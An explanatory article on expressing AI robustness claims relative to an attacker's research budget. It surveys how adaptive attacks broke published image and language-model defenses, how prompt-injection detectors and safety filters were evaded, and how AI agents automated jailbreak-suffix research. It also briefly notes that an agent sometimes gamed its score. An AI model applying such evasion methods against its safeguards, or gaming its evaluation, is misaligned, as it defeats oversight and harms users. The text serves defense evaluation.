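# Stating AI robustness relative to the attacker's research budget

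## What a robustness claim assumes about the attacker

A robustness claim is a statement of how rarely an attacker can make an AI system fail in a specified way, or how much effort or money that takes. Developers make such claims about the models they release and about safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Researchers make them when they publish a new defense and report that the attacks they tried on it failed. All of these claims depend on assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, which parts of it they can reach, and how much work they will put into finding a successful attack. Security researchers have standard terms for these assumptions, and in classical computer security they also measure the amount of work. Tests of language models usually lack a comparable measure, which has become more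 of a problem since AI agents began to invent attacks themselves.

### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose an assistant built on a large language model reads its user's email and drafts replies. A stranger wants it to forward a private message.

A claim that an email assistant can resist an attacker needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. Suppose a stranger wants the assistant to forward one of the user's messages. The stranger can send the user one email and knows how the assistant's filter works, but cannot touch the model itself. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could alter the model directly. They also argue that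 critics must stay within the stated threat model to refute a claim. By that rule, someone who gets the messages by stealing the user's password has learned something useful but has not refuted a claim about attacks by email.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its gradients, which show how the output would shift with each small change to the input. Anyone has this access if the assistant runs on a model that can be downloaded freely. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. There are also levels of access in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for each possible next word from those who see only the finished text, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge.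 Whatever the access, testers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a convention that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues add that a defense that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

A prompt injection is text placed in data a model reads, such as a stranger's email, that makes the model follow the attacker instead of its user. In a harmless version used for testing, researchers inject text meant to make the model print "Hacked" instead of its answer. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, after an assistant refuses to write a fraudulent message, the user finds a wording that gets it to comply. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by whose intent the attack violates, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.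 NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly and calls the email case indirect prompt injection.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests. For the assistant, it might be a passage the user can paste in front of any request for a fraudulent message. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the term strictly. Applying the method must be automatic, or trivial for a person, and the answers must match what the model would give without safeguards.

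Testers score attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempted targets on which an attack achieves its goal. If the stranger's email works on 30 of 200 test mailboxes, the rate is 15%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the world, points out that the rate has meaning only within a threat model. Rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. The rate also doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) describe two hypothetical models asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test that allows ten attempts gives a success rate of 100% for both.

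The value of a robustness test depends heavily on where the test emails come from. A tester who sends the assistant 500 injection emails from a public collection is using fixed attacks, which nobody changes in response to the defense. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the assistant's filter and rewrites the email until it passes. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to fixed attacks necessary but very limited evidence of robustness, because their designers tuned those attacks against older defenses.

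Robustness claims often become part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), quoting an older safety standard, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A company might write one for the email assistant, using test results and an estimate of how many strangers will attack it to argue that no more than a certain number of mailboxes will leak in a year.

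### Finding an attack and running one

An attacker has a research budget and an execution budget. The research budget is what they may spend on finding or improving an attack method, and the execution budget is what they may spend on running an existing method against a target. A universal jailbreak takes far more effort to find than to use. The search may take an expert weeks, but afterwards anyone who has the text can use it by pasting it.

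Some attack methods are hard to classify as research or execution because they include a search of their own. GCG, a well-known white-box attack, assembles a short string of text fragments by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues count 500 rounds of 512 queries for a single string, or about a quarter of a million queries. This search counts as execution if the attacker has to repeat it for the next request, and as research if the same string works for every later request.

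Several recent measures of attack cost count execution only. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts at which an attack reaches success rate τ; Budget@90% is the number of tries it takes to succeed on 90% of harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation as well as attempts. They take the share of trials that succeed within λ steps,

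R(λ) = (trials that succeed within λ steps) / (all trials),

and plot it against the arithmetic operations that the target model, the judging model and any attacking model have used up by then. Their results show how far an execution cost depends on the method in hand. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a success rate of one half. A set of eight ready-made prompt templates needed about 23 trillion. An attacker who knows only GCG therefore pays some seventeen times as much as one who knows the templates, and the price of inventing either method appears nowhere in the accounts.

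If an attack takes many resources to run, that is reassuring only until somebody finds a more efficient method, and nobody knows when that will happen. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a small difference in an attack's running time, such as one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, does not mean robustness has increased.

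*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) gives figures for both budgets in one project. An AI agent ran 100 experiments to improve attack algorithms against a safeguard model, with a limit of 10¹⁵ operations each, or 10¹⁷ in all. The final test allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack. The limit on computation on the target model was therefore a third as large for all the research as for a single attack in the final test. This comparison leaves out the computation the agent itself used and the work behind the 33 published attacks it started from, each of which came from other people's research.

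### Two forms of claim

The standard definitions of robustness have no place for research effort. In the guide by Carlini and colleagues, one common measure, familiar from work on image classifiers, is

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε.

Here f is the model, x an image with correct label y, x′ an altered copy, D the distance between the two images, L the size of the model's error, and E the average over images. Researchers call ε a perturbation budget, but it limits how far the attacker may alter the image, not how much work the attacker may do. The maximum covers every permitted alteration, including those that nobody knows how to find. As the guide explains, it usually can't be computed exactly, so testers approximate it, in most cases with the worst input their own attacks found. The result therefore depends on the tester's effort, which the formula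 doesn't include. A hurried or unimaginative tester finds a smaller error, which makes the system look safer than it is.

An author who reports such a test can put the result in either of two forms. The figures in the examples are invented.

| | Fixed form | Budget form |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Attacks A₁ to Aₙ each succeed at most a fraction e of the time. | An attacker who follows research process P with budget B finds, with probability at most d, an attack that succeeds more often than e. |
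| In symbols | ASR(Aᵢ) ≤ e for every i from 1 to n | Pr[ ASR(A) > e ] ≤ d, where A is the best attack that P yields for B |
| Example | Each of 500 published injection emails works on at most 1% of test mailboxes. | Two experienced testers with white-box access, an AI coding agent and 200 hours have at most a 10% chance of writing an email that works on more than 1% of test mailboxes. |
| Counterevidence | One listed attack with a success rate above e | Repeated runs of P at budget B that produce such an attack more often than d allows |

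Both forms assume a threat model. The probability d is there because research is partly luck, and repeating the same process may give a different result. For example, two runs of the agent in *Claudini* produced very different algorithms.

A budget claim is stronger than a fixed claim whenever P starts by trying the known attacks and B is large enough to try them all. If one of the attacks A₁ to Aₙ succeeded more often than e, every run of P would find it, sampling error aside, and the probability of finding a successful attack would be 1. A budget claim with d below 1 rules this out, so it implies the fixed claim. The fixed claim does not imply the budget claim, because a system may resist all 500 emails on a list but fail against a 501st that a competent attacker could write in an hour. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

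A claim in the budget form is uninformative unless it specifies both P and B. If B is zero, the attacker finds nothing, so the claim holds even for a model with no defense. If B is unlimited, the claim probably fails for every model on the market, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. A claim that "a determined attacker" is unlikely to succeed could mean anything between these extremes. Specifying B alone does not help much, because a novice and an expert would achieve different things in 200 hours. The result also depends on the attacker's starting materials. The agent that Panfilov and colleagues used did far worse when it began from one earlier attack than when it had the full library of 33.

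The case for the budget form draws on two recent demands. Nasr and colleagues ask authors to test defenses against adaptive attackers who spend "considerable resources". Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least survive a particular kind of P, automated attack research, in which an AI agent proposes, codes, tests and revises attack methods with little or no human help. As recently as 2020, the key message of *On Adaptive Attacks* was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

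Neither demand comes with a number. Nasr and colleagues assume a large supply of computing power without giving its size, because they want to know whether a defense works, which they treat as separate from how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours offers no security in the cryptographer's sense. Carlini and colleagues had gone further and asked testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary. That is a sensible standard for judging whether an idea is sound, but no real tester is infinitely thorough. A defense that survives testing has survived a finite amount of work, and stating robustness relative to a budget requires the author to report that amount. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue on practical grounds that real attackers have limited means and weigh cost against gain, which is why classical security rates a system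 by its work factor, the computational effort needed to breach it.

### Who relies on these claims

People who write and review defense papers deal with robustness claims most often. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes the usual claim in such papers, that a method "withstands all evaluated attacks", as fragile, because it is hard to validate and a later attack can overturn it. A reviewer of such a fixed claim has to guess how hard the authors tried to break their own work, when they had good reason to stop trying.

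Laboratories need robustness claims to decide whether to release a system. In a worked example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer pays a red team, a group of people who attack the system, and records how many harmful requests each member gets answered against the hours they spend evading safeguards. The developer then estimates whether that much effort would deter the attackers it worries about, novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and does not deploy the assistant if the remaining risk exceeds a set threshold. A success rate on a fixed list of attacks would not help with this calculation, because it does not measure the hours an attacker needs.

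Government testers already measure something close to a research budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures a safeguard by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind, and what they assume. Those assumptions include how much research the threat actors can do.

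## Checking a claim that rests on fixed attacks: the record of broken defenses

One way to judge a claim that rests on fixed attacks is to look at what happened to similar earlier claims. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers designed new attacks against each of about forty published defenses, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. A reviewer can learn what to check in the next paper from the researchers' explanations of why the first tests missed the weakness.

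### Image classifiers and hidden gradients

The early cases concern adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Most attacks use the gradient to repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error. Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly, so breaking a defense lowers this figure.

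Defensive distillation was an early defense that looked very strong. The designer trains one network, then trains a second on the probabilities the first one outputs instead of on plain labels. In the original test, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that it also stopped a second known attack.

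That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the known attacks failed. Distillation inflates the scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. This brings the gradient close to zero, so an unmodified attack has almost nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled the network on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% with three new attacks. Testing distillation against the second known attack had added little evidence that it was robust, because both known attacks relied on gradients.

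In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven hid their gradients. Some contained a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so that a gradient computed for one draw was misleading for the next, or ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. An attacker can get around the first obstacle by substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and the third by restating the problem in different variables.

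These techniques broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly:

- PixelDefend, which cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from 46% accuracy to 9%.
- A set of image transformations fell from over 60% to 0%.
- Random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to 0%. Its designers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".
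- Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, fell from 50% to 0%.
- A defense that randomly switches off neurons ended at 0%. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single step.
- A detector based on the distance between an image and its neighbors ended at 5%.
- Defense-GAN, the partial break, kept 55%.

The attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps.

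Researchers proposing defenses responded by testing them more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this was enough, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and broke every one. Eight of the breaks allow a direct comparison.

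| Defense | Reported | After the new attack | Why the first test missed the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | The defense breaks gradients on purpose, and the authors ran no attack that works from the model's own outputs |
| The Odds Are Odd, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Known attacks leave images that are abnormally confident or abnormally close to a decision boundary, and a new attack can avoid both |
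| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels altered | A median of 14.8 altered pixels fools it | The authors designed their attacks against the classifier without its defense |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% | Numerical instability ruined the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% accuracy | 0% | The main attacks stopped after 10 steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% | The authors averaged the results of failed attacks when they should have averaged gradients |
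| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 32% | The attack did not average over the defense's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% accuracy | 37% | The attack could improve its own score without changing the model's answer |

The other five defenses did no better. New attacks reduced the accuracy of a classifier with an unusual training objective to below 0.5%, an ensemble of low-precision models to 1.5%, and a classifier with a two-part detector to 0%. They fooled a generative classifier at least 90% of the time. A defense for speech recognition raised the distortion an attacker needs only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

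Some of these figures were wrong only because the original evaluations used a small execution budget. For the ensemble-diversity defense, Tramèr and colleagues kept the original type of attack and first tripled its step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps instead of 10 brought it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions to 7%. To reach 0%, they needed a different attack that nobody had published when the defense appeared. Breaking k-Winners Take All took far more computation. The attack averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per image.

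Most of the researchers who proposed these defenses had tried to attack them, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense. The word "adaptive" in a paper therefore doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses using only known techniques, which they fitted to each target.

### AutoAttack: a better test that became a fixed one

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often tested badly, because someone must tune each attack's settings for each defense. They therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow gradients and adjust their own step size, a third is another white-box method, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Each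 white-box run takes 100 steps, and Square Attack makes 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. Anyone could repeat the test and get comparable results, which was an improvement on letting each author choose the attacks.

AutoAttack computes new altered images for each model, but it is a fixed attack in the sense that nobody redesigns it for the defense under test. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test and said it was not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues soon found cases that it missed. Both groups tested four of the same defenses, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. They also could not apply AutoAttack directly to many of the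 defenses they studied, such as detectors. They proposed an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, somebody can build a non-robust defense that stops it. A designer who keeps adjusting a defense until it passes AutoAttack may build such a defense by accident.

The standard leaderboard for image defenses covers more than 120 defenses and lists their accuracy under AutoAttack beside their best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Readers can therefore see where a later attack has done better. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites AutoAttack's fixed settings as one reason for its popularity. Fixed settings help in comparing models, but an AutoAttack score alone does not show what future attackers can do, because it reflects no research into the particular defense.

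### Language models

Much the same has happened to defenses for language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection on two agents, one built on the small open model Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B. Three of the defenses detect suspicious text, four change what the model reads, and one retrains the model. The test set had 100 cases in which text from a tool, such as an email or a review, contains instructions for the agent to harm its user or steal data.

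Against the benchmark's own fixed injections, the defenses cut attack success on the Vicuna agent from 56% to as little as 12%. After Zhan and colleagues optimized a string of text against each defense, every success rate was above 50%. For injections that order a directly harmful action, the fixed attacks succeeded against the Llama agent an average of 14% of the time with no defense and 5% with a defense, while the adapted attacks succeeded 87% of the time. Because the adapted attacks did much better against the defended agent than the fixed ones did against the undefended agent, the 14% was due to weak injections as well as to the model.

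They also measured how much adapting an attack to a defense raises its success rate. One defense flags text that reads like gibberish, which GCG, the trial-and-error method described earlier, tends to produce. On the Vicuna agent, GCG strings optimized without regard to this filter succeeded 24% of the time, and strings optimized to read more naturally succeeded 76% of the time. A detector from the company Protect AI caught 61% of the original injections on that agent but only 1% of those designed to evade it.

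Each string took about 30 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, so 100 cases took roughly 50 processor-hours. The attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. They did worse on 16 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with much longer texts, where the two defenses they tried let through 31% and 44% of attacks. They did not test combinations of defenses.

Nasr and colleagues ran a broader test, using four kinds of attacker against twelve defenses for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their gradient attacker was GCG, which they found unreliable on language models and used against only one defense. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed a text, received the target's response and a score, and tried again. It made five attempts in each of 32 sessions, or 160 per target, and training updated it between sessions. The search attacker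 used one language model to rewrite the more promising earlier attempts and another to grade them, with up to 800 queries per target. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defenses protect agents from prompt injection by adding something around the model. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The table gives AgentDojo results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The median covers only cases where the search succeeded.

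| Defense | Success of a fixed template | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
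| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Results for the fixed template predict the other columns poorly. The template never succeeded against MELON, but the search attack usually needed only about 20 queries. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack's success rate was 76% when the attacker didn't know about the second run and 95% when the attacker did.

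The reinforcement-learning attacker or the search broke the remaining five defenses. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. RPO, an optimized protective prompt, let through 98% of jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, let through all of them. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case. Data Sentinel, a detector built around a secret key, had reportedly missed almost no attacks in its original tests, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The original tests of these defenses had used fixed collections of prompts or general attack algorithms not adapted to the defense.

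In all 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search.

The contest also shows that a defense may make attacks harder without preventing them. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. With another model, MELON made no such difference. A single verdict of "broken" or "robust" leaves out how much harder a defense makes an attack.

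### What held up

The clearest exception in the record is adversarial training as Madry and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers. The designer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. In the notation of the previous section, the designer looks for the weights θ that minimize E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], approximating the maximum with a gradient attack that is rerun as the model changes.

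*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found two defenses that did not hide gradients. One was adversarial training, and the paper's new attacks did not reduce its claimed robustness. Its accuracy was 47% on small color photographs when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range. The other was a variant of adversarial training. Its original evaluation, which used a strong attack, reported only 16% accuracy under a smaller change, and the retest gave 15%.

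Adversarial training only partly works. At 47% accuracy, the model still mislabels more than half of the altered images, and it gains only limited protection against kinds of alteration that the training did not include. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The designers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. Several defenses for language models have the same weakness. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all learn from attack examples, but Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set does not carry over to new attacks. In their view, image models have gained meaningful robustness only from attacks optimized inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

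Among the language-model results, PIGuard and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted best. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, and 49% of the time with PIGuard. But PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to overcome GPT-5 Mini too, though they did not test this.

### How the choice of targets affects the record

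Researchers who want to show that testing is inadequate have reason to choose defenses they expect to break, so breaking twelve out of twelve does not mean that every defense fails. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of techniques, but left out "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They explain that their attack would be guaranteed to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios, and that the designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce utility. Even so, a reader who counts only the twelve would miss a kind of defense whose structure stops many of these attacks.

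Tramèr and colleagues selected their thirteen defenses more carefully. Each was peer-reviewed and illustrated a different idea, and they reported every result. They had expected one, asymmetrical adversarial training, to resist their attacks. It was among the few that kept some robustness, with 37% accuracy in one version and 11% in another.

Defenses failed less often in broader samples. The 2018 study covered every defense claiming white-box robustness at one conference, except two with proofs, and two of the nine claims held up. Croce and Hein tested the largest set, and only about a quarter of their models lost more than 10 points. That share is probably too low, because AutoAttack misses weaknesses that a tailored attack finds. Selection thus explains some of the near-perfect failure rates, but a reviewer should still expect a defense tested only against fixed attacks to lose much of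 its reported robustness once an expert studies it, unless its design gives a specific reason to think otherwise.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer can often spot a weak test without running a new attack. The first four signs below come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and the others from the case studies by Tramèr and colleagues.

- **Weaker attacks do better than stronger ones.** A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, and an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against a black-box one.
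- **Unlimited changes do not bring complete success.** The error-correcting defense had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when every pixel could move by half its range. That is enough to turn any image plain gray, so no classifier could really do so well.
- **Random guessing succeeds where the attack failed.** A search guided by gradients should find at least what chance finds.
- **Larger changes do not help the attacker.** Success should rise with the size of the permitted alteration.
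- **The adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one.** This was true of mixup inference with an adversarially trained model, and it suggested that the authors had not really adapted the attack.
- **The attack was still improving when it stopped.** Authors should show that more steps and more repetitions no longer change the result.
- **The authors wrote their own version of a standard attack.** In one of the thirteen cases this version left out a normal step of the method, which made the attack look much weaker than it was.

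The absence of these signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat checking for signs of hidden gradients as sufficient, although the signs do not cover every case. Several of the signs also require a measure of distance between inputs, which text lacks. For a language model, the most useful questions are where the attack prompts came from, whether anyone changed them after seeing the defense, and whether anyone who knew how the defense worked had tried to get past it. Nasr and colleagues advise authors to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

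A reviewer who wants more than warning signs has to find someone to break the defense, and few people have a record of doing so. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the work on distillation, the 2018 and 2020 studies and the twelve-defense study. The twelve-defense study had fourteen authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also used the hundreds of contestants. The studies count steps, queries and processor time, but give little idea of how many hours people spent understanding each defense and designing the attack. Those hours are the main part of the research budget, and experts did not have time to do the same for every new paper, at least before AI agents began to break published defenses too.

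## What AI agents achieve when they do the attack research

AI agents can now do much of the work of inventing an attack. In the best-documented project, agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed 33 published ones on two open models. Agents did worse in 2025 when researchers asked them to break published image defenses one at a time, often because they could not get a defense's code to run. In other experiments from 2026, agents attacked with little more access than an ordinary user has, and the results depended heavily on the number of attempts and the choice of attacking model.

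### How the loop works

Panfilov and colleagues built the loop in *Claudini* from ordinary programming tools. The agent is usually Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, running in the coding tool Claude Code. It can submit jobs to a computing cluster, and it starts with 33 published attack methods, their past scores, and a script that scores any new method. The agent writes an algorithm that searches for a suffix, a short string to add to a prompt, rather than writing the attack text itself.

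The score is a quantity called token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens (words or fragments of words) the attacker wants the model to output, and p is the probability the model assigns to each. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the attacker's text.

Each round has four steps:

1. The agent reads its log of earlier attempts and looks through the existing methods and their scores.
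2. It proposes a new method or a change to an old one, and writes the program.
3. It submits the program for testing. The new algorithm searches for a suffix until it has used a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The agent may not change this cap, the length of the suffix or the target model.
4. It reads the resulting loss, notes what to try next, and starts again. The new method joins the library.

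The researchers then run the methods on held-out targets, which the agent has never seen. Without this step, a method could score well just because it suited the training examples.

People still assembled the library, wrote the scoring script and, in one experiment, moved the agent to a new model whenever progress stalled. They could also step in when the agent got stuck or gamed its score.

### Results against two models

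One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that developers can place in front of another model as a filter. It classifies messages as safe or unsafe under a given safety policy. The agent looked for algorithms that generate suffixes that make the filter skip its reasoning and pass a harmful request. The agent worked on a single request, and the researchers tested the results on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran the project twice, with 100 rounds each time, and the second agent had no access to the first one's findings.

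The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a large model trained to resist prompt injection. The agent spent 100 rounds on three smaller models, and never worked on the target itself. It tried to force each smaller model to output random sequences of ten tokens. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can only succeed by searching well. The researchers then ran the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign with 50 instructions, using the harmless test in which the model must print "Hacked".

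| Target | Best published method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 48% (19 of 40 requests) | 75% (30) in one run, 80% (32) in the other |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 82% (41 of 50 instructions), after tuning | 100% (50) |

On the filter, the published methods overfit the training request. The best of them, I-GCG, reached a loss of 0.02 on that request but 0.91 on the test requests. The best method from the second run reached 0.13 in training and 0.23 on the test requests.

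The gap may be smaller than these results suggest. For each run, Panfilov and colleagues report the method with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests, so luck helped to select it. The same is true of the best published method, but it was chosen from fewer candidates. They also removed parts of some published methods, such as components that discourage refusals, to compare the search algorithms alone, and some of those methods might have done better in their original form. Nasr and colleagues had already reached 96% against a MetaSecAlign model by other means, so 82% is the previous best only among algorithms of this type. Still, a lead of at least 11 requests out of 40, in two separate runs, is hard to explain by chance or by these choices.

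The algorithms also need the target's gradients whenever they run, so they work only on models whose weights the attacker has, and the results do not mean that an outsider could attack a commercial product this way. Only the algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, and it still had to search for suffixes on that model itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers note that the search works directly on token numbers, so some of the strings it found may not turn back into the same tokens when written out as text. An attacker who gets a request past the filter still needs the model behind it to answer.

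The figures for the filter differ between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave a 40% success rate for v53, the best method that had not gamed its score. The latest version gives 75% for the v53 of its first run, but its appendix still gives 40%. The paper does not explain the change, though the experiment's design did change in at least one way, from a run of 189 variants to two runs of 100. Anyone who cites the result should say which version it comes from. Both versions report 100% on Meta-SecAlign, though they credit different methods.

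### What the agents' success depended on

The library made a very large difference. In a separate experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Panfilov and colleagues gave agents either all 33 methods or only GCG, the trial-and-error method from 2023. The table shows the lowest training loss each agent reached.

| Agent | Starting from GCG only | Starting from the full library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
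| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The agents with only GCG could still use the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 found one of the missing methods online and downloaded a smaller model to help with it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress. A library of attack methods is easy to copy once someone has built it, and Panfilov and colleagues have published theirs, along with the new attacks.

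Results in the same table vary widely by agent. With identical materials, GPT-5.5 ended with a loss about nine times that of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and both independently arrived at the same idea. But only GPT-5.5 discovered that a suffix longer than the target sequence can instruct the model to repeat that sequence.

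To test whether ordinary parameter-tuning software could have done what the agents did, the researchers ran Optuna, a standard tool that searches for good settings, on 25 of the published methods. Optuna got 100 trials for each method, or 2,500 in total, while the agent ran 100 experiments. The agent had passed Optuna's best result by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd method reached a loss ten times lower. Optuna's settings also stopped improving on held-out targets while the training loss kept falling. Measuring research budgets only by the number of trials would therefore rank these two attackers in the wrong order.

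The advantage varied by model. The earlier version reports the average loss on held-out sequences for each of five models. The best agent-written methods averaged 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models the agent had practiced on, the tuned method did better, scoring 3.16 against 4.17 and 4.49 for the two best agent-written methods. A defender who tested that model with only the newer, agent-written methods would have underestimated how vulnerable it was.

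The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings, and they did not produce a fundamentally new kind of attack. The best method from the first run against the filter combined two earlier algorithms, MAC and TAO. The best from the second run added a general technique for escaping dead ends to another earlier algorithm, MC-GCG. In this technique, the search disturbs its current solution and starts again from there. Most of the few ideas that were new to this kind of attack were escape techniques of this sort.

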